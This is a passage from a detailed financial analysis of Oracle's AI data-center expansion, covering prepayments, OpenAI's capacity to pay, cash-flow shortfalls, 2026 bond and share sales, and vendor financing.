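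Some evidence suggests that Oracle could refill its data centers as contracts expire. According to AlphaSense's summary, customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPU capacity in the quarter to August, and Oracle had renewed or resold expiring capacity at prices 20% above the earlier contracts. This is encouraging because people had feared the chips would quickly become obsolete. But Oracle got those prices during a shortage, and the expiring contracts dated from when its cloud business was far smaller. If it had to resell OpenAI's capacity in the early 2030s, it would need to find buyers for much more.

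### Contracts where the customer pays for the chips

By spring 2026, Oracle was signing most of its large AI contracts on terms that reduced its own spending. Either the customer pays in advance and Oracle uses the money to buy GPUs, or the customer buys the GPUs and Oracle installs and runs them.

A prepayment works much like a loan from the customer that Oracle repays in computing services, and accounting rules treat it that way when the customer pays long before receiving the service. If a customer paid $1 billion two years ahead and Oracle's borrowing rate were 6%, Oracle would record about $124 million of interest expense over the two years and then about $1.124 billion of revenue when it delivered the service.

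When customers supply their own chips, the cost of those chips stays out of Oracle's accounts. Oracle presumably charges these customers less, since it provides only the space, power, networking and operation. The example below uses invented numbers for a single site, with a 17-year lease at $1 billion a year and other running costs of $0.5 billion. It ignores interest and tax.

| | Oracle buys the chips | The customer supplies the chips |
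|---|---|---|
| Oracle's spending on chips | $20 billion | $0 |
| Customer's payments per year | $7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Oracle's rent and running costs per year | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Oracle's cash gain after five years | $7.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain or loss if the customer stops after three years | −$3.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Rent still to pay at that point | $14 billion | $14 billion |

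When a customer supplies the chips, Oracle gives up some profit but no longer risks $20 billion on equipment. The lease is the same either way, however, and if the customer removed the chips, Oracle would have none to rent to somebody else. Prepayment gives similar protection against a customer who stops paying, and Oracle keeps the chips.

Oracle (2026) reported in June that prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts came to $75 billion. This saves Oracle about one and a half times what it planned to raise in February. Most of the $75 billion had not arrived as cash. Oracle received $4.6 billion of long-dated prepayments in FY2026 and another $11.4 billion in the following quarter, which raised its reported operating cash flow. The rest is a mix of chips that customers supply and money they have yet to pay, and Oracle does not give the split.

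These terms seem to apply mainly to contracts that Oracle signed after November 2025. On the December earnings call, Oracle still said customers "may" choose to supply their own chips, and by then the $300 billion OpenAI contract was three months old. The terms of the newer contracts let Oracle add more than $30 billion of AI business in the summer of 2026 without changing its plans to raise capital. They do much less to reduce the cost of the older backlog, which Oracle was raising money for in February.

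### OpenAI's ability to pay

OpenAI's annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, so OpenAI's current revenue would not cover an average year of the contract even if it had no other expenses.

OpenAI already spends more than it takes in. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported, which implies costs of nearly $21 billion, or $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Some of those costs are for computing that the Oracle contract may replace, so it would be wrong to add the full $60 billion a year to them. But OpenAI also buys computing from other companies, and it cannot devote all its revenue to Oracle.

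The main reason to expect OpenAI to pay is its growth. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Oracle's average annual bill would be 60% of OpenAI's revenue at $100 billion a year, and 30% at $200 billion. The payments will probably also start below the average and rise as sites open. But OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly moved in the two months to the end of November. That is too short a period to establish a trend, but OpenAI needs to at least double its revenue within the next few years for the contract to look affordable.

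Until then, OpenAI has to pay partly with money from investors. Oracle's revenue from the contract therefore depends on whether investors keep funding OpenAI's losses and on how many people pay for ChatGPT. Oracle says it generally takes no collateral for what customers owe it. If OpenAI ran out of money, Oracle would probably have to claim any unpaid bills alongside OpenAI's other unsecured creditors and look for new customers for the capacity.

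The harm to Oracle would depend on the reason for the failure. If OpenAI lost its customers to a competitor, that competitor would need computing power, and Oracle might rent out the same chips at a decent price. If demand for AI turned out to be smaller than expected, other developers would cut back at the same time and prices would fall. The 20% premium on renewals is reassuring only about the first case.

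Oracle says it is confident that OpenAI will meet its commitments. Oracle probably knows more about OpenAI's finances than outsiders do, but it also has a strong incentive to sound confident.

On 20 November, Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract, including credit from suppliers. It warned that any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This funding is for building the data centers, and OpenAI still has to find the money to rent them.

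In its annual report five months earlier, Oracle had warned that some of its customers might be "highly leveraged" and that its credit checks and prepayments "cannot fully eliminate" the risk that they would fail to pay.

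## What Oracle's cash flow accounts show

In FY2026, Oracle's operations produced a record $32.0 billion of cash, but the company spent $55.7 billion on servers and other equipment, so free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Oracle still had net income of $17.1 billion. Oracle had a cash shortfall because it pays for equipment up front and collects rent on it over several years.

Capital expenditure was 13% of Oracle's revenue in FY2024, 37% in FY2025 and 83% in FY2026. In the quarter to August 2026 it reached 147%, so revenue could not have covered it even before other expenses.

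### The shortfall quarter by quarter

Oracle published the figures used in this table in September 2026. The last column excludes long-dated customer prepayments, which first appeared in the quarter to May. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Prepayments | Free cash flow without prepayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to August 2025 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
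| Quarter to November 2025 | 2.1 | 12.0 | −10.0 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Quarter to February 2026 | 7.2 | 18.6 | −11.5 | 0 | −11.5 |
| Quarter to May 2026 | 14.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 | 4.6 | −6.5 |
| FY2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 | 4.6 | −28.3 |
| Quarter to August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 11.4 | −16.8 |

Oracle bills most software support a year in advance, so cash arrives unevenly and single quarters can be misleading. Twelve-month totals are steadier. Free cash flow was minus $13.2 billion over the year to November 2025, the last period reported before the February raise, according to OpenCapital's *Oracle ORCL Cash Flow Statement*. It was minus $28.7 billion over the year to August 2026, or minus $44.7 billion without customer prepayments. The apparent improvement since the winter therefore comes from customers paying early, and the underlying gap has kept growing.

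In February, analysts forecast free cash flow of minus $23.6 billion for FY2026, almost exactly the reported result. But that result included $4.6 billion of prepayments and more spending than Oracle had planned. In March, Oracle still expected capital expenditure of $50 billion for the year. It had spent $39.2 billion by the end of February, which left $10.8 billion for the final quarter, but it spent $16.5 billion in that quarter.

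### How Oracle covered the gap

Free cash flow leaves out dividends, debt repayments and money raised from investors. The next table includes them, in billions of dollars, with payments shown as negative numbers.

| | FY2026 | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Capital expenditure | −55.7 | −28.5 |
| Dividends | −5.8 | −1.6 |
| Debt repayments | −9.2 | −4.2 |
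| New borrowing | 46.1 | 0 |
| New shares and convertible stock | 5.0 | 19.9 |
| Short-term financing of equipment | 3.3 | −0.8 |
| Investments sold, minus investments bought | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Change in cash | 20.5 | 7.6 |

Oracle started FY2026 with $10.8 billion in cash. Without the $51 billion it raised from new borrowing and convertible stock, it would have ended the year about $20 billion short, unless it had cut spending.

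Oracle held $31.3 billion in cash on 31 May 2026. Without the $30 billion from the notes and convertible it sold in February, and with nothing else changed, it would have held less than $2 billion, with $7.2 billion of debt due over the following year.

Oracle's FY2026 cash includes a one-time $4.3 billion from SoftBank's purchase of the chip company Ampere in November 2025. Free cash flow excludes this money because it came from selling an investment. The sale also partly explains why Oracle reported net income of $6.1 billion that quarter but operating cash flow of only $2.1 billion. The $2.7 billion gain counted toward net income but not operating cash flow.

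### The contrast with larger rivals

In September 2025, an analyst said in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* that none of Oracle's competitors had gone cash flow negative in a quarter. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were also spending heavily on AI data centers, but they had much larger existing businesses to fund them.

The contrast narrowed in 2026 as the larger companies' spending reduced their free cash flow. A company whose free cash flow shrinks but stays positive can still buy its equipment without outside money, though it may have to borrow if it also wants to buy back shares. Oracle's free cash flow had already turned negative before it announced the raise. Its debt due in more than a year rose from $85.3 billion in May 2025 to $100.0 billion in November.

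Comparing capital expenditure between these companies also makes Oracle look somewhat better. Safra Catz, then its chief executive, told analysts in September 2025 that leasing the buildings was much cheaper than its competitors' approach. It is cheaper at the start. A company that builds its own data center records the construction cost as capital expenditure, while Oracle mostly pays rent, which reduces operating cash flow for 15 years or more. If two companies had identical data centers, the one that leased could therefore report much higher free cash flow in the year of construction.

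### How to count customer prepayments

Operating cash flow in the quarter to August 2026 was 184% higher than a year earlier. Without the $11.4 billion of prepayments, it would have risen 44% to $11.7 billion, still outpacing the 30% rise in revenue.

A prepayment works like a loan that Oracle repays in services. When it delivers them, Oracle will record revenue but receive no more cash. Unless customers keep making new prepayments, later operating cash flow will look weak relative to revenue. Most of this effect is probably more than a year away. Oracle's "other non-current liabilities", which it expects to settle after more than a year, rose by $12.0 billion during the quarter, about the same amount as the prepayments.

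There is a case for counting the prepayments, however. Oracle can keep the cash as long as it delivers, and customers provide it for particular chips, some of which Oracle may already have bought. Excluding the prepayments but counting the chips they paid for overstates Oracle's need for outside funding. The reported gap of $5.4 billion makes Oracle's finances look too strong, but the adjusted gap of $16.8 billion probably makes them look too weak. The adjusted figure is more useful for judging whether Oracle's existing business can pay for the construction program, and the reported one for judging how much money Oracle had to find that summer.

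Oracle publishes another measure, "net cash outlay for capital expenditures". It starts with capital expenditure, then subtracts customer prepayments and short-term financing for equipment. (When Oracle repays some of that financing, it adds the repayment back.) The calculation for the quarter to August 2026 was:

- Capital expenditure: $28.5 billion
- Minus customer prepayments: $11.4 billion
- Plus repaid short-term financing: $0.8 billion
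- Net cash outlay: $18.0 billion

Oracle's operating cash flow without prepayments was $11.7 billion, which is $6.2 billion less than its net cash outlay. This shortfall equals the reported gap of $5.4 billion plus the $0.8 billion of repaid financing. Subtracting the net cash outlay from the full operating cash flow of $23.1 billion would give a surplus of $5.1 billion, but it would count the prepayments twice, because they both raise operating cash flow and lower the net cash outlay.

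All these figures count equipment when Oracle pays for it. At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $5.3 billion of unpaid capital expenditure, up from $3.0 billion a year earlier. The $5.3 billion will appear in the cash flow of later quarters, as Oracle pays it.

### Spending plans for FY2027

The two figures in circulation for Oracle's FY2027 spending are about $70 billion, which is net cash outlay, and $90 to $95 billion, which is total capital expenditure. Oracle expects customers and short-term financing to cover the difference of $20 to $25 billion. Neither figure includes chips that customers supply themselves.

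| | Total capital expenditure | Net cash outlay |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026, actual | $55.7 billion | $47.7 billion |
| FY2027, expected | $90–95 billion | About $70 billion |
| Spent in the quarter to August 2026 | $28.5 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Left for the other three quarters | $61.5–66.5 billion | About $52 billion |

Total spending would have to slow from $28.5 billion to around $21 billion a quarter for Oracle to stay within the forecast. That is possible, since deliveries of chips and buildings are lumpy, but FY2026 is a reason for caution. Oracle would have needed a similar slowdown in the spring of 2026 to meet its $50 billion forecast, and spent $5.7 billion too much. (On the net measure it finished below $50 billion, but its March forecast was for capital expenditure.)

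In June, Oracle said it expected to raise about $40 billion in FY2027 through debt and equity, which by a rough calculation would cover most of its cash shortfall for the year. If operations produce $31 billion without prepayments, as they did over the year to August 2026, a net cash outlay of $70 billion would leave Oracle $39 billion short. Dividends of about $6 billion and debt repayments of $7 billion would increase the shortfall to $52 billion. Oracle would have to take the remaining $12 billion from the $31.3 billion it held at the start of the year. If capital expenditure came in $10 billion above the forecast and customers paid for none of the excess, that reserve would fall to about $9 billion.

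### Interest, dividends and job cuts

Operating cash flow is already net of interest, so subtracting interest from free cash flow would count it twice. Oracle paid $3.9 billion of interest in FY2026. Its income statement shows a higher expense, $4.6 billion, partly because interest on the notes it sold in February is due every six months, and Oracle had not yet paid any by the end of May.

Interest expense rose 55% from a year earlier to $1.43 billion in the quarter to August 2026, or $5.7 billion a year at that rate. Operating income rose 57% and was still about 4.7 times interest expense. Oracle also has plenty of room under the main financial condition of its $10 billion bank credit line, which it signed in March 2026 and had not drawn on by the end of May. The condition requires earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to be at least three times net interest. The ratio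 for FY2026 was roughly eight, based on figures in the annual report from Oracle (2026) rather than the lenders' exact definitions.

Oracle's interest costs would rise even if it borrowed only enough to replace its old debt. Between March 2026 and April 2027, $8 billion of its notes fall due. These notes have rates between 1.65% and 2.80% and cost Oracle $188 million a year in interest. Replacing them at 5.8%, the average rate on the February notes, would cost $464 million a year. Oracle has another $10.1 billion of debt to repay in FY2028.

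Oracle had no cash left after capital expenditure in FY2026, so it was in effect borrowing to pay its $5.8 billion in dividends. Canceling the dividend would have closed only a quarter of the cash shortfall. Oracle had already almost stopped buying back its own shares, spending just $93 million on buybacks that year.

Oracle also cut jobs. During FY2026 it adopted a restructuring plan that would cost up to $2.1 billion, largely in severance pay. Its annual report lists the adoption of AI across some functions as one reason for the plan. Oracle had about 141,000 full-time employees on 31 May 2026.

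Job cuts use up cash before they save any. Oracle paid out $1.2 billion under the plan in FY2026 and still owed $567 million at the end of the year. Some savings had appeared by the quarter to August 2026, when combined spending on sales and marketing, research and development, and services was $389 million lower than a year earlier, equivalent to about $1.6 billion a year. The cuts may not explain all of this drop, and they may also have reduced costs elsewhere in the company. The layoffs may improve Oracle's profits, but they pay for very little of the construction, since $389 million is only 1.4% of what the company spent on equipment in the same quarter.

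### Why profitable data centers use up cash

A company that keeps investing can lose cash for years even if every investment is good. In the previous section's hypothetical example, Oracle spends $20 billion on chips for a site, then takes in $5.5 billion a year for five years after rent and running costs. The last column shows what happens if Oracle starts one such site every year.

| Year | Cash from one site | Cash from starting a new site every year |
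|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$20.0 billion | −$20.0 billion |
| 1 | $5.5 billion | −$14.5 billion |
| 2 | $5.5 billion | −$9.0 billion |
| 3 | $5.5 billion | −$3.5 billion |
| 4 | $5.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 5 | $5.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Total | $7.5 billion | −$37.5 billion |

Every site makes money, but by the end of year 3 the company has paid out $47 billion more than it has received. Two years later, the gap is still $37.5 billion. If the company instead doubled the number of new sites each year, its free cash flow would fall from minus $20 billion to minus $34.5 billion and then to minus $63.5 billion.

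Oracle's actual spending has grown even faster than that, tripling in FY2025 and rising by a factor of 2.6 in FY2026. The FY2027 forecast implies an increase of about two thirds. Rent from the earlier sites can catch up with spending only as this growth slows, so negative free cash flow is to be expected at this stage whether the contracts are good or bad.

Chips also lose value, so Oracle spreads the cost of its servers and networking equipment over six years, an expense called depreciation. In the example, depreciation is $3.3 billion a year, which reduces the site's annual profit from $5.5 billion to $2.2 billion. When the five-year contract ends, the chips are still worth $3.3 billion on paper, and Oracle has to earn that much from them in the sixth year to justify that value.

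A shorter estimate of useful life would make Oracle's reported profits much lower without changing its cash flow. At the end of May, its computers, networks and other machinery had cost $59.6 billion. Spread over six years, that is $9.9 billion a year. Over four years it would be $14.9 billion, and the extra $5 billion equals about a quarter of Oracle's operating income in FY2026. These figures are approximate because some of the machinery is older or has a different lifespan. Investors who doubt the six-year estimate can look at cash flow instead, but it doesn't distinguish a chip that will earn rent for six years from one that will be useless in two.

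### Margins on AI capacity

Oracle does not report profits for its AI data centers separately. The closest figure is for its whole cloud and software business, which includes the older database products. After direct costs and sales expenses, that business kept 63% of its revenue in FY2025 and 59% in FY2026. In its June 2026 annual report, Oracle attributed the decline to the cost of expanding its cloud infrastructure and said it expected cloud and software expenses to keep growing for the next few years.

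A better guide to the new capacity is how much costs rose as infrastructure revenue grew. These figures leave out sales expenses.

| | Quarter to August 2025 | Quarter to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $3.35 billion | $7.39 billion | $4.04 billion |
| Cloud and software expenses | $3.61 billion | $6.40 billion | $2.79 billion |
| Depreciation, whole company | $1.35 billion | $3.16 billion | $1.81 billion |

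If the new infrastructure caused the entire increase in expenses, Oracle kept $1.25 billion of the additional $4.04 billion in revenue, a margin of 31%. The same method gives about 23% for FY2026 as a whole. Depreciation probably accounts for most of the added cost, so the margin depends heavily on the six-year estimate of useful life.

The true margin could be higher or lower than 31%. Some of the increase in costs may have come from Oracle's cloud applications and software. New data centers also cost money before they are full, so margins may improve as customers move in. But job cuts elsewhere in the cloud and software business may have offset part of the increase. The 31% also leaves out interest, which rose by $505 million over the same period. Subtracting all of that would reduce the margin to 18%.

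Both figures are far below what Oracle earns on its older products. The whole cloud and software business had a margin before sales expenses of 72% in the quarter to August 2025 and 63% a year later. Total profit has grown so far because revenue has risen fast enough to offset the lower margin. But a 31% margin leaves less room for price cuts than a 72% margin. If customers renewed at prices 20% lower and costs stayed the same, the 31% margin would fall to about 14%.

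### Equipment that was not yet earning anything

On 31 May 2026, Oracle had $40.0 billion of "construction in progress", up from $16.5 billion a year earlier. This was mostly servers, networking equipment and fittings that it had not yet put into use in its data centers. It made up about a third of the original cost of all Oracle's property and equipment. Oracle had paid for most of it, but it brought in no revenue and Oracle had not started to depreciate it.

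Comparing Oracle's current revenue with its total spending therefore underestimates what the equipment can earn, but current profits do not yet include its depreciation. If the whole $40.0 billion went into service with a six-year life, depreciation would rise by $6.7 billion a year. Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in FY2027, or $22.6 billion more than in FY2026, and much of that increase depends on getting this equipment running.

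The accounts also give no results for individual contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the OpenAI sites earn more or less than the rest. Oracle reported no significant write-downs of property from FY2024 to FY2026, but this is weak evidence about the newest sites. Companies generally write down equipment only after signs that future income will not cover its cost, and many of these sites have barely begun to earn. In a note to its FY2026 accounts, Oracle says that if demand changes or key customers cannot meet their obligations, it may have to reassess whether it can recover what it spent.

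## Whether the February plan held

Between February and early December 2026, Oracle raised $70 billion from investors, $20 billion more than the top of its February target. It kept to the even split between debt and equity. But it sold bonds again in November, after telling investors in February, March and June that it did not expect to sell more that year.

| What Oracle planned in February | What it had done by early December |
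|---|---|
| Raise $45–50 billion in calendar 2026 | Raised $70 billion |
| Raise about half through debt and half through equity | Raised $35 billion each way |
| Sell a modest amount of mandatory convertible stock | Sold $5 billion in February |
| Sell up to $20 billion of shares gradually on the market | Sold all $20 billion, nearly all of it between mid-June and the end of August |
| Sell bonds once, early in the year | Sold $25 billion in February and $10 billion in November |
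| Keep an investment-grade rating | Kept it, though Standard & Poor's cut the rating to one notch above junk in July |

The $70 billion is the value of securities sold, before fees. It leaves out bank loans, leases, customer prepayments and credit from suppliers.

### The June plan and the share program

On 10 June, Oracle (2026) announced that it expected to raise about $40 billion in FY2027 through debt and equity. Half of this was the $20 billion share program that Oracle had announced in February and not yet used, though the headline *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) made the full amount sound like an addition to the February plan.

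Oracle's reports make it fairly clear that the $20 billion of shares it sold in the quarter to August came from the program announced in February. In March, Oracle (2026) told investors that it had "not yet initiated" the share program. In June, it reported $5 billion of equity fundraising for FY2026, all from the February convertible, and described the $20 billion of share sales planned for FY2027 as "previously announced". In September, it reported that it had completed $20 billion of at-the-market sales under a program it had already disclosed, and February's was the only such program it had announced.

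Anyone who treats the two plans as separate gets $90 billion, by adding June's $40 billion to February's $50 billion. The totals by fiscal year can mislead as well. Oracle raised $48 billion in FY2026 and $40 billion in FY2027 up to early December, or $88 billion altogether, but $18 billion of that came from the bonds it sold in September 2025. Taking those out leaves $70 billion for calendar 2026:

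| When | What Oracle sold | Debt | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Notes | $25 billion | |
| February | Mandatory convertible stock | | $5 billion |
| June to August | Shares, at the market price | | $20 billion |
| November | Notes | $10 billion | |
| November | Shares, in a single offering | | $10 billion |
| Total | | $35 billion | $35 billion |

Oracle's share count had barely risen by 12 June, so it must have sold almost all of the $20 billion of summer shares in the eleven weeks or so to the end of August, at roughly $1.75 billion a week. Buyers of the February notes had lent $25 billion relying on Oracle to raise this equity, which it was not obliged to do.

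The other $20 billion in the June plan was new. Under analysts' February forecasts, the original plan would have funded Oracle well into FY2028. By June, the expected FY2027 funding gap had grown from about $21 billion to about $39 billion, and the February plan was no longer big enough.

### The October cap

At an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October, Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money from the capital markets through FY2030, which ends in May 2030. Half would be equity and half debt. Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow* that the limit did not include the $20 billion of shares Oracle had sold over the summer.

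The cap did not change Oracle's fundraising plan for FY2027. Oracle had raised $20 billion of the $40 billion it planned in June, leaving $20 billion to raise. In October, investors learned that Oracle did not intend to raise any more in the three years after FY2027. Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, called the remaining $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle".

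Five days later, on Monday 2 November, Oracle sold the whole amount, so it has no room left under the cap for the next three and a half years.

Oracle can still sell new bonds to pay off old ones, because the cap excludes refinancing. The company has $10.1 billion of debt to repay in FY2028 alone, and replacing all of it at the average rate Oracle paid in November would cost about $785 million a year in interest. The cap also excludes data center leases and credit from suppliers, because it covers only money from the capital markets.

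### The November shares and notes

Oracle raised $10 billion by selling 86.2 million shares at $116 each, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). That was 11.2% below the last closing price listed in the preliminary prospectus, $130.67 on Friday 30 October. At that price, Oracle would have needed to sell only 76.5 million shares to raise the same amount.

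Some of the 11.2% was a discount to attract buyers for a large block of stock. But the share price also fell after Oracle disclosed the sale. It was down 3.5% before the market opened on Monday, according to Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). The banks set the final terms later that day, so the discount to the share price at that time was probably less than 11.2%.

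Waiting to sell the stock increased the dilution for shareholders. At $164.58, the example price in its February prospectus, Oracle would have needed to sell 60.8 million shares to raise $10 billion. In November, it took 86.2 million, or 42% more. Those new shares equal about 3% of the shares outstanding in June and are in addition to the shares sold over the summer.

The $10 billion of notes came in five parts. The table sets each one beside the February note with the nearest repayment date.

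| Due | Amount | November rate | February rate | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.00 billion | 7.000% | 4.55% | 2.45 |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% | 4.95% | 2.50 |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% | 5.35% | 2.50 |
| 2037 | $2.50 billion | 8.000% | 5.70% (due 2036) | 2.30 |
| 2046 | $1.50 billion | 8.650% | 6.55% | 2.10 |

To find the average rate, multiply each rate by the size of its part, add the results and divide by the total:

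(2.00 × 7.000 + 1.75 × 7.450 + 2.25 × 7.850 + 2.50 × 8.000 + 1.50 × 8.650) ÷ 10 = 7.77%

Oracle's borrowing rate rose by about 2.4 percentage points in nine months, after adjusting for the length of the loans. At the February rates for matching dates, the November notes would have paid an average of 5.39%. February's fixed-rate notes actually averaged 5.8%, which makes the unadjusted increase only about 2 points, because they had about 16 years to run on average, compared with about 9 for the November notes, and longer loans usually carry higher rates. Oracle borrowed $7.75 billion for 30 or 40 years in February but sold nothing due after 2046 in November.

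Oracle will pay $777 million a year in interest on the November notes, $238 million more than it would have paid at February's rates. Part of that difference may reflect changes in Treasury yields. The new interest adds about 14% to Oracle's annualized interest expense from the summer.

Oracle expected to receive about $9.9 billion from the shares and about $10 billion from the notes after costs. As in February, its filings allow it to spend the money on general corporate purposes, including dividends and acquisitions. Each sale could have gone ahead without the other, so buyers of the notes again had no guarantee that the share sale would be completed. This time they only had to wait two days to find out, because both sales were due to close on 4 November.

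### "Does not expect to issue additional bonds"

The November notes departed from what Oracle had told investors in February and March. In June the company had broadened its statement slightly from bonds to debt, saying it did not expect to issue additional debt that year. The September results release did not repeat the statement.

The June version is the hardest to reconcile with what followed, because Oracle made it in the same paragraph as the $40 billion plan. Oracle already knew then that it wanted another $20 billion in FY2027 from some mix of debt and equity. Both statements could hold only if Oracle waited until January to May 2027 to issue any new debt, but it sold the notes about two months before that period began.

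Maxson explained the amount by telling investors that Oracle needed up to $20 billion more for the rest of FY2027. This doesn't explain why Oracle didn't wait until January, as it probably could have. It held about $39 billion at the end of August. If its operations produced as much cash in the autumn as a year earlier, and it spread its remaining equipment spending evenly over the rest of the year, it would still have had around $20 billion at the end of November without selling anything.

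The more likely reason is that waiting had drawbacks. Once Oracle had announced that it would sell another $10 billion of stock, investors had reason to hold off buying until it did. Oracle also could not call itself fully funded while half of its FY2027 fundraising was still to come. These are guesses about its motives, though, and Oracle's own explanation was about how much money it needed.

If Oracle broke a promise by selling more bonds, it was not a contractual one. The February notes had no covenant against further bond sales, so their holders could not demand early repayment.

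What Oracle gave was a forecast, along with a list of things that might change it. US securities law generally protects a company whose forecast turns out wrong if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings. An investor who sued would usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false when it made it. (Oracle's wording did vary. The legal notice at the end of the March release calls the same statement "our intention not to issue additional bonds", and an intention is something a company controls, whereas an expectation might depend on events.)

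Investors who relied on the statement still have a fair complaint. Oracle fully controlled whether it sold bonds in 2026, and it presented the single sale as part of being transparent with them. The damage to lenders was limited, because Oracle matched the extra $10 billion of debt with $10 billion of equity, which ranks behind debt.

Ehsan calls the October cap a firm commitment, and it is more specific than the February statement. But Oracle set it out in a press release, which lenders cannot enforce, and it has to last for 43 months, when the February expectation lasted nine.

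### What "fully funded" rests on

Oracle's statement about funding the OpenAI contract appeared on X on Friday 20 November, a minute after the US stock market closed. Dina noted that Oracle did not say which media reports it was rejecting in advance. Oracle also called itself the first hyperscaler to be "fully funded for this investment cycle". This is an odd claim to make, because a company that can pay for its data centers from its own cash flow doesn't need to announce that it has finished raising money.

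"Fully funded" does not mean that Oracle has all the cash in the bank. It means that the cash it has, plus what it expects to receive from its business, its customers and its suppliers, should cover what it expects to spend. The claim rests on three targets from the investor day, which Oracle repeated in the statement:

- Free cash flow turns positive in the second half of FY2028, which runs from December 2027 to May 2028.
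- Free cash flow exceeds $30 billion in FY2029.
- From FY2029, Oracle pays for its growth from its own cash.

The table is a rough budget for the rest of FY2027, showing roughly how much the November money matters. It starts with the $31.3 billion Oracle held at the end of May plus the $7.6 billion it added over the summer, and uses Oracle's forecast for net cash outlay, which already deducts customer prepayments. In the first column, operations produce as much cash as in the same nine months a year earlier. In the second, they produce 44% more, the growth rate in the quarter to August. Both operating cash figures exclude customer prepayments, and all amounts are in billions of dollars.

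| September 2026 to May 2027 | No growth in operating cash flow | 44% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| November shares and notes, after costs | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Operating cash flow | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| Net cash outlay on equipment | −52 | −52 |
| Dividends | −5 | −5 |
| Debt repayments | −3 | −3 |
| Cash at the end | 18 | 27 |

Without the November sales, Oracle would have finished the year about $2 billion short in the first case and with only $7 billion in the second. Those sales give it a reasonable cushion for the six months from June to November 2027, when it still expects to spend more than it earns. The claim to be fully funded is therefore plausible if spending stays within the forecast, though Oracle's capital expenditure in FY2026 exceeded its forecast by $5.7 billion.

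The FY2029 target is a much bigger step. *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reports that analysts had expected negative free cash flow that year. Oracle expects capital expenditure to peak in FY2027 and FY2028 and then fall, but the investor day coverage gives no figure for the decline.

Oracle (2026) set a revenue target of at least $225 billion for FY2030, up from an expected $90 billion in FY2027. Steady growth between the two would be about 36% a year and would put FY2029 revenue at $166 billion. In FY2026, Oracle's operations turned 41% of revenue into cash, excluding prepayments. At that rate they would produce $68 billion in FY2029, and Oracle could spend at most $38 billion on capital expenditure and still have $30 billion left. At 50%, the limit would be $53 billion. In either case, capital expenditure would have to fall by at least 40% from the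 $90 to $95 billion planned for FY2027, while revenue kept growing by more than a third each year.

That combination is possible because revenue follows spending with a delay. The sites that Oracle equips in FY2027 and FY2028 would still be filling up in FY2029. Maxson said Oracle would add seven gigawatts in the next couple of years and pass ten gigawatts by the end of FY2028. Adding those seven gigawatts by May 2028 would mean about one gigawatt a quarter, a little more than the 0.85 gigawatts Oracle delivered in the quarter to August.

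Prepayments make the target harder to reach, because Oracle has already received and spent the cash for some of the services it will deliver in those years. The target also depends on OpenAI, because much of the new capacity is for OpenAI and its own payments under the contract are part of the cash flow that is supposed to finish funding it. If those payments came late, Oracle would have less money while it still had sites to finish.

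Self-funding would also limit how fast Oracle can grow. Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026) reported that self-funding would start in FY2029, while the cap runs until a year after that. If a customer offered Oracle another contract the size of OpenAI's in 2028 and required Oracle to buy the chips, Oracle would have to turn it down, find a supplier or customer to pay for the chips, or go over its cap.

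### How vendor financing fills the gap

Vendor financing is credit from a supplier. A chip maker, for example, delivers servers now and lets the buyer pay over several years, usually with interest. Oracle told investors in October that it expected vendor financing, prepayments and customer-supplied chips to "reduce upfront cash requirements" until its free cash flow turned positive.

Unlike prepayments and customer-supplied chips, supplier credit leaves Oracle owing money, on fixed dates, whether or not anyone is renting the chips.

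At the hypothetical site from the earlier sections, Oracle needs $20 billion of chips and receives $5.5 billion a year for five years after rent and running costs. If the supplier lets Oracle pay in four equal yearly installments at 7% interest, about what it paid on its shortest notes in November, each installment is $5.9 billion.

| Year | Oracle pays for the chips up front | Oracle pays the supplier over four years |
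|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$20.0 billion | $0 |
| 1 | $5.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 2 | $5.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 3 | $5.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 4 | $5.5 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 5 | $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Total | $7.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

With supplier credit, the most that Oracle ever has to find from other sources is $1.6 billion instead of $20 billion. In exchange, it pays $3.6 billion in interest. (If Oracle paid up front, it would probably have to borrow the $20 billion from someone else and pay interest on that, so supplier credit isn't necessarily the more expensive choice.)

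The arrangement works well as long as the customer's payments arrive before the installments fall due. If the customer left after three years and Oracle couldn't rent the chips to another customer, Oracle would still owe the last $5.9 billion of installments. It would lose $7.1 billion on the site, compared with $3.5 billion if it had paid up front with its own money. In both cases it would owe the remaining rent on the building. A supplier may also ask for the chips as collateral, which the covenants on Oracle's notes generally allow.

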